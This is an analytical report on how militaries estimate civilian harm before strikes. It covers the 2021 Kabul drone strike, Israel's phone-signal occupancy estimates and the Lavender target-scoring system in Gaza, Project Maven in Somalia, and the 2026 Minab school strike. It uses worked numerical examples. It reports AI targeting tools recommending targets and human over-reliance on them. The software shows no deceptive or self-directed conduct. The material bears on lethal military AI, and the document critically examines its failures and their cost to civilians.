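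Recalibration would fail if it relied on the military's existing counts. Suppose planners forecast no civilian casualties for 1,000 strikes, and 100 of those strikes kill civilians. If the military detects only 2 of every 21 cases, as it did with air video in Afghanistan, it will record about 10 of the 100. An analyst who compared the forecasts with these records would conclude that the forecasts were right 99 percent of the time, when the true figure was 90 percent.

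The same arithmetic may explain part of the gap between the coalition's data and the survey in Iraq. With detection that poor, a true rate of 20 percent would appear as about 2 percent. The coalition reported 0.6 percent, so other causes must account for the rest, perhaps rejected reports, lost records or the choice of region. The estimate is rough because the 21 Afghan cases came from a different war and were not a random sample.

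A better test would choose strikes at random, including those nobody had complained about, investigate them on the ground, and compare the results with the original estimates. Khan and Gopal did much of the fieldwork such a test would need, and the military holds the estimates. The test would have to exclude some strikes because nobody made an estimate for them. In al-Jadida in 2017, for instance, planners did not make even an informal estimate just before the bombing because snipers were an immediate threat.

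### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

During the American evacuation of Kabul, a US drone crew followed a car through the city for about eight hours. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that the operators believed it carried Islamic State fighters and explosives. They fired when the car was in a residential compound. It was a civilian vehicle, and its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was on his way home to his family.

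The strike killed ten civilians. CIVIC, an organisation that works to protect civilians in war, lists them by name. Three were men: Ahmadi, his son Zamir, 20, and his cousin Naser, 30. The other seven were children: Ahmadi's sons Faisal, 16, and Farzad, 10, together with Arwin, 7, Benyamin, 6, Malika and Somaya, both 3, and Hayat, 2.

Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, led the investigation. His team interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved, and attributed the deaths to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike that killed* (2021). Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) reported that Said found no violation of the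 law of war and no criminal negligence by any individual, and that he described "an aggregate process breakdown" involving many people.

Video showed a child in the compound two minutes before the launch. Said told reporters that nobody noticed the child at the time, CBS News reported. It is unclear from Said's public findings how many civilians, if any, the crew expected to harm. The Pentagon kept the full report classified and released a one-page fact sheet, according to Just Security's *The Missing Kabul Drone Strike Report*.

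Said warned against drawing wider conclusions from a "very unique" strike, which the crew had carried out quickly and under a serious threat of attack. But Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that Said's own account casts doubt on the methods behind the whole drone programme. The pressure in Kabul was unusual, but the same error, misidentification, caused most of the incidents in McNeal's breakdown and led the coalition to bomb the Razzo house. The crew also had time to watch Ahmadi, but eight hours of surveillance did not help because they interpreted what they saw to fit what they already believed.

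### When the target is a civilian

A collateral damage estimate forecasts harm to civilians, assuming that the target is lawful. In Kabul, the crew took the driver, Ahmadi, for a fighter, so any estimate they made would have left him out. It would have been one person too low even if no one else had been in the compound.

The identification also affects how many bystanders a planner expects. A planner who thinks a car is on its way to an attack may expect few people to gather around it, but if the driver is coming home from work, his family is likely to be close by. If the car holds no attackers or explosives, destroying it also brings no military advantage, so any civilian deaths would be disproportionate.

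Suppose a crew is 80 percent sure that a car carries two attackers. If they are right, they expect no civilians nearby. If they are wrong, the two people in the car are civilians and five relatives are standing around it.

| | Identification correct | Identification wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Crew's probability | 80% | 20% |
| Civilians killed | 0 | 7 |
| Military gain | Two attackers stopped | None |

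An estimate that assumes the car was identified correctly is zero civilian deaths. The average over both possibilities is 1.4 deaths (0.2 × 7). A commander given only these numbers would not know that there is a one-in-five chance of killing seven civilians with no military benefit. The crew could report this in one sentence: "We expect no civilian deaths if this is the right car and about seven if it is not, and we think there is a one-in-five chance that it is not."

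Such a sentence would help a commander only if the crew estimated its chance of error realistically. A crew affected by confirmation bias might put that chance at 1 percent, which would reduce the average to 0.07 deaths and make the strike look safe. To judge whether 1 percent was realistic, the commander would need a record of how often equally confident crews had been wrong, including in cases where nobody had checked who was in the car.

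## Estimating civilians from phone signals in Gaza since 2023

Since October 2023 the Israeli military has reportedly estimated how many civilians are in many of the buildings it bombs in Gaza without checking the buildings themselves. It compares phone activity across a neighbourhood with the level before the war, treats the result as the share of residents who have stayed, and assumes that every building has kept the same share. Even if the estimate is right on average, it can be badly wrong for the building being targeted.

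The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led groups attacked southern Israel, killing about 1,200 people and taking more than 250 hostages. On 13 October, according to a Human Rights Watch analysis of Israel's digital tools, the military ordered all residents of northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south within 24 hours. Officers planning strikes there then had to estimate how many residents had left.

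### From phone signals to a number for one building

The military has long used a map that splits Gaza into 620 sectors of several city blocks each, according to Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, a legal analysis of the method. An automatic system counts the active phones in each sector from the signals that reach mobile phone towers. By comparing phone and Wi-Fi use with pre-war volumes, the military works out roughly what share of the residents remain. An intelligence officer then applies that share to the target building:

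Estimated civilians = residents of the building before the war × share of the sector's residents who remain

If half of a sector's residents seemed to have left, a building that had housed 10 people counted as holding 5. The military typically did not watch the building to see who was inside.

In October 2023 the military showed journalists part of this system at an office in Beersheba, where large screens displayed a map of Gaza divided into 620 sections, each coloured by how many of its residents had left. Officers said the map helped them decide what the military could do in each place and which weapons it would use.

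In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what appears to be data from the same system in the source code of the military's public evacuation website. For each of the 620 blocks, the code listed population figures, the number of attacks so far and the surnames of the largest families. The military had apparently published this by mistake. Human Rights Watch could not confirm where the data came from or how the military used it.

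The evidence for the last step, from a sector to a single building, comes mainly from anonymous soldiers. One told the Washington Post, in an investigation that the NZ Herald republished, that his unit had orders to use a program to estimate civilian casualties for a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The analyst divided the number of people in a district, counted from phones, by the number thought to live there. If the result, the occupancy rate, was 25 percent or less, the program showed a green light, and the building could go to a commander for a decision. The soldier was stunned by how simple this was. He said that without the software, the military might have telephoned people to ask whether they were at home, which would have been slower but more accurate.

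Other people told the same investigation that the software also used image recognition on drone footage. Units may therefore have made their estimates differently, and some estimates were probably better than the one this soldier described.

### Errors in the inputs

The population figures in the leaked data matched a ten-year-old census. Just Security points out that more than a quarter of Gaza's people were born after it. A household of 12 with three children born since the census might therefore be counted as 9, which would make its estimate a quarter too low whatever share of the neighbourhood had left.

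The system cannot distinguish a phone with a flat battery from one whose owner has left the area. Israel cut the power lines to Gaza, Gaza's only power station ran out of fuel, and the fighting damaged the phone network. By December 2023 the lack of electricity and generator fuel had left mobile phones inoperable, according to *Communications & Information Dynamics in Gaza* (2023), a report by the Emergency Telecommunications Cluster, a humanitarian network. If half of a sector's residents remained and half of their phones were dead, the system would show 25 percent occupancy, low enough for a green light. The soldier who described the traffic light said the calculation did not account for phones that were off or out of power.

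He also complained that it ignored children without phones. How much this matters depends on what the software compares. If it compares the number of phones now with the number before the war, and a family of six leaves with its two phones, the four people without phones do not distort the estimate. The estimate will be wrong if the people who stay own fewer phones per person than the people who left. That is quite likely, since those who cannot leave include elderly and disabled people and orphans, as the political analyst Muhammad Shehada explained in +972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty in order to bomb them* (2025).

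The soldier's formula, however, divides by the number of residents. Before the war, Gaza had 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions for about 2.3 million people, or roughly 45 for every 100 residents. If the program counted each phone as one person, a district that nobody had left would appear about 45 percent occupied. It is unclear from his account whether the program corrected for this.

Phone towers also give only an approximate location, so a phone near the edge of one sector may be counted in the next. Because people move, an estimate made in the afternoon can miss a family that comes home to sleep before a strike several hours later.

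Errors of location and timing could make the estimate too high or too low, but old census figures and dead phones both make it too low, and their effects multiply. If the household figure is a quarter too low and half the phones in a sector are dead, the estimate would be 37.5 percent of the true number (0.75 × 0.5).

### When families shelter together

Even with perfect inputs, the estimate for a single building can be wrong, because people in a war tend to gather in large groups. Suppose a sector has 100 buildings that each housed 10 people. Half of the 1,000 residents have left, and the other 500 have crowded into 25 of the buildings. The phone count measures the departures exactly, so the officer estimates 5 people for every building, but those 25 buildings hold an average of 20 people each and the other 75 are empty.

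| Buildings | Estimate for each | People actually in each | Total people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 20 | 500 |
| 75 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The average is exactly right, but if the limit is 10 civilians per strike, all 100 buildings pass even though 25 of them hold 20 civilians each.

The average is also right only if the military picks buildings without regard to who is at home. According to *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, officers often picked buildings because a target was at home. They used software called "Where's Daddy?", which tracked the phones of people the military had marked as targets and sent an alert when one of them entered the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function. In the example, a building that a target has just entered cannot be one of the 75 empty ones, so it would hold 20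 people, four times the estimate. A method that is unbiased across the neighbourhood would thus greatly underestimate the number of people in the buildings that the military struck. It is unclear whether officers raised the estimate after such an alert.

Instead of "5", the officer could more usefully report that the building is probably empty but has about a one-in-four chance of holding 20 people. That would give the commander an obvious reason to ask someone to check. The uncertainty comes from missing information, and one phone call might resolve most of it.

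### The casualty limits

The effect of a bad estimate on decisions depended on the limit officers compared it with. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that the Israeli military had loosened its rules immediately after the Hamas attack. According to Reuters' summary of the findings, *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, the new rules let mid-ranking officers strike a wide range of targets where up to 20 civilians were at risk. *Data, Decisions, and Death*, a 2026 commentary from the Arab Reform Initiative, gives the previous limit as 10.

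An order of 8 October 2023 allowed strikes in Gaza to endanger a total of up to 500 civilians each day, according to Common Dreams. Country News reported that the military removed a limit on the cumulative number of civilians it could endanger each day, and that on a few occasions the high command approved strikes it knew would endanger as many as 100 people.

Abraham had published similar numbers eight months earlier, based on interviews with six intelligence officers. One said that the limit for a junior militant in the first weeks was 20 civilians, and another said 15. They said that in previous wars the military had allowed no civilian deaths in attacks on low-ranking militants. In this war it sometimes accepted more than 100 for a senior commander, and one source said that about 300 were approved for the attempt to kill Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander. By comparison, a US general in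 the campaign against the Islamic State had to phone the head of Central Command about a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

The limits changed during the war. An officer whom Abraham calls B. said that the limit for junior militants fell from 15 to five after the first week. This made attacks difficult, "because if the whole family was home, we couldn't bomb it", so the military raised the limit again. By April 2024 it had stopped generating large numbers of junior targets for strikes on homes. Abraham's sources attributed this partly to American pressure and partly to a wish to save bombs. By then, most homes had also been damaged or destroyed and most of the population had moved, so the databases linking people to houses were less useful.

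Outside counts show the consequences of the early rules. Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as in any comparable period it had recorded anywhere, according to *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*.

Several of +972's sources blame the scale of civilian deaths more on these permissive limits than on mistaken estimates. The worked example partly supports them. With a limit of 20 instead of 10, the 25 crowded buildings would pass even if the officer knew exactly who was inside, so a better estimate would not rule them out. The estimate matters more for large buildings. An apartment block that housed 100 people passes a limit of 20 if the system shows 20 percent of residents remaining. If the true share is 60 percent, the strike endangers 60 people.

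A general limit also doesn't vary with the military advantage of each attack, which may be very small when the target is one junior fighter at home. The officers told Abraham that they applied the limit to all suspected junior militants without weighing each case separately.

### When the person is the wrong person

Software also generated targets. The Gospel, which proposes buildings and other structures, let the military produce 100 targets a day, whereas analysts had produced 50 a year, according to Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff quoted in the NZ Herald. Lavender, which scores people from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants, marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. Abraham reports that officers checked a random sample of several hundred of them and found that about 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The military then approved Lavender for general use.

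Suppose the military strikes 100 homes, each containing one marked man and 15 other people, all civilians, which is within the limit for each strike. If every strike kills everyone inside and 10 of the marked men are not militants, the results differ from the plan as follows.

| | As planned | With 10 wrong identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Militants killed | 100 | 90 |
| Civilians killed | 1,500 | 1,510 |
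| Civilians killed in strikes with no military gain | 0 | 160 |

Total civilian deaths rise by less than 1 percent, so an officer who looked only at the casualty estimate would hardly notice the error. But in each of ten homes, the military would kill 16 civilians for no military gain. As with the driver in Kabul, the casualty estimate cannot show this because it assumes that the identification is correct. A casualty allowance raises the death toll of each wrong identification. With an allowance of zero, the ten errors would kill 10 people instead of 160.

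The 10 percent figure is uncertain. It applies to the score threshold in force when officers took the sample, and B. said that on days without enough targets they attacked at a lower threshold. The software then started to flag police and civil defence workers. The sample also tested affiliation with Hamas, a looser criterion than being a lawful target.

Many of the mistakes came from phone data. B. said the most common error occurred when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or someone else, and the military then bombed that person at home. Such data could therefore mislead officers about who the target was, where he was and how many people were around him. If all three judgments relied on phone signals, checking one against another would provide only weak confirmation.

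Accounts of the human check differ. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The NZ Herald report describes reviews lasting from three minutes to five hours, and says that the military cut the number of pieces of human intelligence required to confirm a Lavender result from two to one. In some cases soldiers attacked without any confirmation. Both accounts may be accurate for different units and stages of the war.

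### The Israeli military's replies

The IDF (Israel Defense Forces) denies using AI to predict whether somebody is a terrorist, in its published reply to The Guardian, which reported the Lavender story alongside +972. It calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and says analysts must examine each target independently. It also says officers assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike individually, using "a variety of assessment methods", and that commanders judge proportionality on what they know before the strike.

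The denial about prediction is hard to fully accept. Human Rights Watch cites a February 2023 presentation in which the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine learning tool "for finding new terrorists" by rating people. It believes the tool was either Lavender or another built on the same technology. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) observes that the military does not seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

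The military's reply contradicts the soldiers less directly on civilian estimates. "A variety of methods" could include phone counts, and the reply does not rule out cases in which a phone count was the only method. The military also told The New York Times that it had changed its rules of engagement but insisted that its methods "adhere to the rules of law", The Forward reported. A general limit is compatible with individual assessment if officers treat the limit as a ceiling and still weigh each strike below it, but Abraham's sources say that officers did not do this.

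The military told the Washington Post that its tools had, "if anything", reduced collateral damage and made the process more accurate. It has not published its estimates beside the results, which could support this claim. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, cautions that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection. It is well established that the sector map exists, because officers displayed it. It is less certain that officers routinely relied on it for single buildings, but separate investigations by +972 and two American newspapers support that claim.

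### Whether the method breaks the law

Just Security argues that Israel's practice violates the duty to take feasible precautions because the military failed to gather information about civilians that it could have obtained before attacking, and ignored warnings that the method was inaccurate. The argument relies partly on a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for an international tribunal and held that commanders must "set up an effective intelligence gathering system". It also relies on Israeli precedents, including the Shehadeh commission, which blamed poor intelligence about the neighbours.

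Israel has not defended the method publicly, so Just Security sets out the arguments it would expect Israel to make. These are that the military may have had no feasible way to get better information in the first days of the war, that a rough estimate may have been better than none, and that Hamas's use of human shields limited what the military could do. Just Security accepts that these points may hold for some strikes, perhaps many, but not that they can justify a general policy of attacking without seeking reasonably available information. Gaza is only about 25 miles long, drones watch it constantly, and the military can observe any building within minutes or even seconds.

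This reply makes a good case that the military could have looked, but a weaker one that looking would have shown who was inside. In Afghanistan and Iraq, aerial video regularly missed people inside buildings, and a drone over a house in Khan Younis would have the same limitation. It might show laundry, generators or people at the door. A telephone call would reveal more, though it might also warn the target.

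Whether there was time for checks is a harder question. Adam Raz, an Israeli historian quoted in the NZ Herald, calculated that the military hit about two targets a minute at the height of the bombing. No force could study each building at that rate, but a military that chooses such a pace cannot easily cite it to show that checks were not feasible. Lack of time is a much stronger reason to skip checks before striking a rocket crew about to fire than before striking a junior militant asleep at home, who will often be there the next night.

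### The case for checked statistics

Just Security accepts some uses of statistics and gives an example from the Second World War, when Allied mathematicians estimated German tank production from the serial numbers of captured and damaged tanks. Their estimate was 246 a month, compared with 1,400 in traditional intelligence reports. German records later showed that the figure was 245.

The success of that method supports using phone data to estimate how many people remain in a whole sector. It gives less support for inferring who is in one house from the fact that half the neighbourhood has left. Similarly, a gunner could not have worked out how many tanks were behind the next hill from the monthly output of German factories.

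B., the officer who used Lavender, gave a different reason for relying on statistics. He trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger probably did distort judgement after 7 October, and they don't affect a fixed formula. But the comparison favours the formula only if someone has measured its error rate. People also choose the limit that officers compare its result with.

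Just Security proposes combining phone estimates with reconnaissance before a strike and a count of civilian casualties afterwards. The military could then adjust the formula for different types of building, terrain and weapon. Just Security notes that no treaty clearly requires reviews after attacks, but argues that they are a feasible precaution, particularly because they don't have to be rushed.

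Such a review would find nothing wrong if it compared only totals, because the forecast and true totals for the sector of 100 buildings are both 500. Reviewers would have to compare the estimate for each building with the number of people found there. They would soon notice that most buildings were empty and some held 20, and officers could report that spread in future. Reviewers would also need to look separately at strikes in which tracking software had placed a target at home.

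The Israeli military rarely attempted such counts, even when it reviewed its attacks, according to Just Security. American and some Israeli officers had repeatedly warned senior commanders that the statistical method was inaccurate.

### Reports from 2025 and 2026

The Israeli military was still using the method in spring 2025, after Israel ended a ceasefire in March. Two intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the military was bombing homes full of people while recording them as empty or nearly empty. Its tables marked a neighbourhood green if between 0 and 20 percent of the population remained. If 80 percent were thought to have left, the military counted two people in a house where 10 had lived. One source said that all of the area his unit covered in Khan Younis was green, "and it clearly wasn't". Both said that most targets since March had been low-level, and that the military carried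 out some strikes without checking that the target was in the building.

In late May 2025, a strike in Khan Younis hit the home of Alaa al-Najjar, a doctor, killing nine of her ten children and fatally wounding her husband. The military said it had targeted "suspects" and that Khan Younis had been evacuated. Its casualty estimate for the house is not public, but in a green area the formula would count a household of twelve as two or three people at most.

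+972 Magazine could also compare the estimate with the outcome for one strike, the bombing of a school that month. The strike killed three times as many civilians as the number of people the military had estimated to be there, so the estimate was too low by at least a factor of three, and by more if anyone survived. One case doesn't show how often this happened, and the military may not know either, because the sources said that it does not count civilian deaths after its strikes.

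Commentary in 2026 has focused on responsibility. Arab Reform Initiative writes that Israel has carried its AI tools over to southern Lebanon, and that Israeli military data imply that 83 percent of the people its forces had killed in Gaza by May 2025 were civilians. It argues that AI amplified existing failures but did not cause them. The percentage does not show how much bad estimates, high casualty limits and attacks on people at home each contributed. In September, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak on the German site netzpolitik.org, discussed an analysis that found that Lavender violated the law of war.

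The pressure for targets came from Israel's leadership, according to Anadolu Agency's *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale getirdi* (2026), which summarises a +972 article from the end of November. Two days into the war, the chief of staff told the cabinet that the military had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly asked why it was not 5,000. By day 35 the military had announced 15,000.

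*Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) argues that AI gave mass bombardment the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions. The phone-based estimate could contribute to that appearance. In the sector of 100 buildings, every strike file would show an estimate of 5 civilians against a limit of 10, including the files for the 25 buildings where 20 people each were sheltering.

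## Project Maven from Somalia to the Minab school strike, 2017 to 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US target data still listed the building as part of a neighbouring naval base, although a barrier had separated the two for about ten years. The US military used the Maven Smart System, which had grown out of an image recognition project, to choose targets for the war. Officials and journalists have disagreed about how much the software contributed to the mistake.

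### From image recognition to a targeting platform

Project Maven's developers trained algorithms on large amounts of aerial video and images, then ran them on live feeds to pick out vehicles and people. The algorithms reached US forces in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation that draws on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Google was the Pentagon's first technology partner on Maven, but it pulled out in 2018 after protests about its part in AI targeting, and the data company Palantir replaced it.

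In new terrain and uncertain conditions, the early models' detection accuracy was below 30 percent, and at times below 10 percent. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) reports these figures from Manson's book. It summarizes Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), The Intercept's version of the investigation. The figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

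In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven's algorithms detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, said that two friends died and that the three were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander still needed to find out who was in it.

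The Maven Smart System helps plan strikes as well as recognise objects. According to Air Force Times, the platform, which is under a $1.3 billion contract, combines satellite imagery, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in one interface, then classifies targets, recommends weapons and generates strike plans. Users can plan a strike in minutes instead of hours or days by clicking, dragging and dropping, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The system therefore covers much of phases 2 and 3 of the targeting cycle, in which analysts identify targets and match weapons to them.

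*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven in the Iran war to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. According to Foreign Policy In Focus, Maven was used in almost all of 13,500 US strikes. The Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status that secures long-term funding, while the military was still investigating the Minab strike.

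### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's analysis, published in November 2026, compares the two years before Maven arrived in Somalia with the two years after. The US had already been raiding and bombing there for more than a decade, mainly against the armed group Al Shabaab. The last row of the table is the second row divided by the first.

| | Two years before December 2017 | Two years after |
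|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The data come from Airwars, which has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* counts between 91 and 167 civilian deaths for the whole campaign, using only incidents that US forces have confirmed or that at least two credible sources reported. US forces have confirmed five deaths, so official figures would be of little use for such a comparison.

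Most of the rise came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 25 civilian deaths in 64 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths occurred because the average strike became about a third deadlier.

The share of harmful strikes rose from one in seven of 64 strikes (about 9) to one in five of 153 (about 31), which is weak evidence that the risk per strike increased. If the risk had not changed, chance would still produce a gap at least this large roughly one time in four. Deaths per strike can also vary widely by chance, because a single strike can kill a dozen people.

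Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support this, but they don't show that Maven caused the rise. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that the Pentagon discloses too little about which strikes used AI for anyone to establish its role.

### The looser strike rules of 2017

The most obvious rival explanation is that the US changed its rules for Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived. President Trump signed a directive that made parts of the country an area of "active hostilities". For most of the Obama years, US forces could target suspected Al Shabaab members only if they judged them a threat to the United States. The directive let them kill anyone they deemed a member, with less prior coordination between military and intelligence agencies, according to The Nation's *Inside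 the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*.

The old rules had also required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The government relaxed that standard and, as Semafor reports, let lower levels of command authorise strikes.

These changes could explain every row of the table. A wider definition of the enemy allows more strikes, and a weaker standard of certainty allows riskier ones. The "before" column includes about nine months under the new rules, so if the rules raised the number of deaths, the difference between the columns understates the increase.

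Airwars could partly separate the two explanations by dividing its record of strikes into three periods: before March 2017, from March to December 2017, and afterwards. A jump in harm per strike in March would suggest that the rules were responsible, while a jump in December would suggest Maven was. The comparison would be imprecise because the first two periods together contain only 64 strikes. The two causes may also have worked together, since looser rules permit more targets and Maven was meant to find more of them.

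It would be better to compare strikes that used Maven with strikes in the same months that did not. Only the military could do this, and it may not have the records. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when journalists asked about a later strike, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. Yet Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* recounts that a US official had earlier said publicly that computer vision was helping to identify threats.

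It is also possible that Maven made strikes safer than they would have been without it under the looser rules. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Somalia was a poor place to test that claim, because a military that expects few consequences from mistakes has less reason to count them. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars, and Manson writes that the operational risks of mistakes were lower there.

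### How a school stayed on the target list

The Minab school building was once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show a single site, but by 2016 a partition separated the school from the base, according to PolitiFact. The school also had its own entrance. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Reuters later found that the school had a website and was active on social media.

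Some pupils were children of Guard officers, and others came from local families, many of them from Iran's Baluch minority. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* quotes a teachers' union representative pointing out that the children were civilians whatever their parents did.

An American analyst noticed the change in 2019. The Decoder, citing the LA Times, reports that the analyst flagged it in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official target database. A US official told the Associated Press that the discovery did not spread widely enough between agencies and military staffs, and that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reports that Central Command then set the strike coordinates using outdated data from the Defense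 Intelligence Agency (DIA).

It is not entirely clear what planners thought they were attacking. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), one person familiar with the strike told the Washington Post that the building was an approved target identified as a factory. Another said an arms depot in the same area was a target, and did not know whether US forces had missed it or mistaken the school for it. Later reports mostly describe the building as part of the naval base.

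In all these versions, the knowledge the military lacked was obtainable, and one of its own analysts already had it. It did not reach the people who needed it because two computer systems were not connected. In Gaza in 2002, by contrast, planners had photographs of the shacks but reportedly had not analysed them.

### The warnings and the decision to go ahead

*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, a July 2026 CNN article by Cohen, repeats the network's finding that key databases contained warnings about badly outdated intelligence on possible Iranian targets, and that senior commanders went ahead despite them. Two sources said that commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab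 school strike, report reveals* adds that analysts could not update all the information before the attack began.

After an order for an extensive assault in the last days of February, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds.

The Hawija estimate left out the danger from stored explosives, and a sentence about it might have changed the decision. At Minab, by CNN's account, the system produced a warning and commanders overrode it. A similar safeguard in the US estimation method requires analysts to warn commanders about old imagery, but it protects civilians only if someone has the authority and time to act on the warning.

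The public accounts do not establish how specific the warnings were, which also matters. A general notice that many files are old gives a commander no reason to doubt one target more than another. A note like this invented example would have been much harder to disregard: "Nobody has reviewed this building since 2013. Newer images show a wall between it and the base, and a playground."

If a review takes two hours per target, 50 analysts working ten hours a day could check 1,000 targets in about four days. With less time, they could have started with fixed buildings close to homes or beside a civilian road. The US also chose when to begin the war, which weakens any claim that checks were not feasible. Commanders could answer that an opening attack depends on surprise and that ships, missiles and officers move once the bombs start falling. That is a good reason to strike a missile launcher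 quickly, but a building that was not urgent could have waited until the next day.

### The death toll and the missing estimate

The strike took place on a Saturday morning, a school day in Iran. When staff heard that bombs had begun to fall on Tehran at around 9:40, they phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. One father left the school with his 10-year-old son and heard the explosions about ten minutes later. Munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound. Erfan writes that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school and its grounds, while Just Security describes three strikes. The United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks.

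Michigan Public (2026) reported that the military had opened a formal investigation by mid-March, after a preliminary assessment found the US at fault. A UN mission later found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Published death tolls range from 108 to 182.

| Who counted | Where the figure appears | Deaths |
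|---|---|---|
| Hospital doctors, on the day | Associated Press | At least 108, probably an undercount |
| UN mission | EconoTimes | 157 |
| Airwars | Associated Press | 157 to 168 |
| No source given for the count | Michigan Public | At least 165 |
| Iranian state media | Associated Press | 168 |
| Iranian state media | The Philadelphia Inquirer | At least 175 |
| Iranian state media | Cohen | 182 (168 children and 14 adults) |

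The highest figure may come from confusing the total with the number of children, since the Associated Press, citing the same state media, gives 168 as the total. Airwars' count is probably the most reliable, because Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name. They were 123 children, all 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 members of staff and five parents who each lost at least one child. A few names could be missing, because Airwars relied on open sources and the Iranian government had shut down the internet and used the deaths for propaganda.

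No pre-strike casualty estimate appears to be public, so nobody outside the military can compare one with these numbers. The estimate may well have been very low. If planners took the building for a naval facility, they would have treated the people inside as military personnel and left them out of the estimate, as happened with the driver in Kabul in 2021. If they took it for a factory, they might have counted some workers. In either case they would not have counted the more than a hundred children, and adding an uncertainty range to the estimate would not have corrected that error.

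If the database had listed the building correctly, planners could have ruled it out without a casualty estimate, because a school with no military use is not a lawful target.

### Old data or too much trust in software

Early reports mostly blamed people rather than the software. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably a human mistake of a kind common in wartime. Semafor's sources also blamed people, though Semafor noted that human reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite pictures.

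Some early suspicion fell on Claude, an Anthropic language model that the military used with Maven. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times describes a smaller role, in which Claude helps intelligence officers identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

According to a summary of Bloomberg's investigation by Erfan, a newsletter writer sharply critical of the Trump administration, officials involved in the unpublished Pentagon review had told Bloomberg by September that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery and staff cuts. The newsletter's title has the Pentagon blaming AI, which goes further than this list of causes.

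Maven let staff build and vet lists of proposed targets in minutes instead of hours. Some people at Central Command reportedly assumed that the system would also flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven recommended the school site as a target.

Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It later added functions to Maven to "re-review underlying intelligence" for anything that would disqualify a target and to flag errors that human reviewers had missed.

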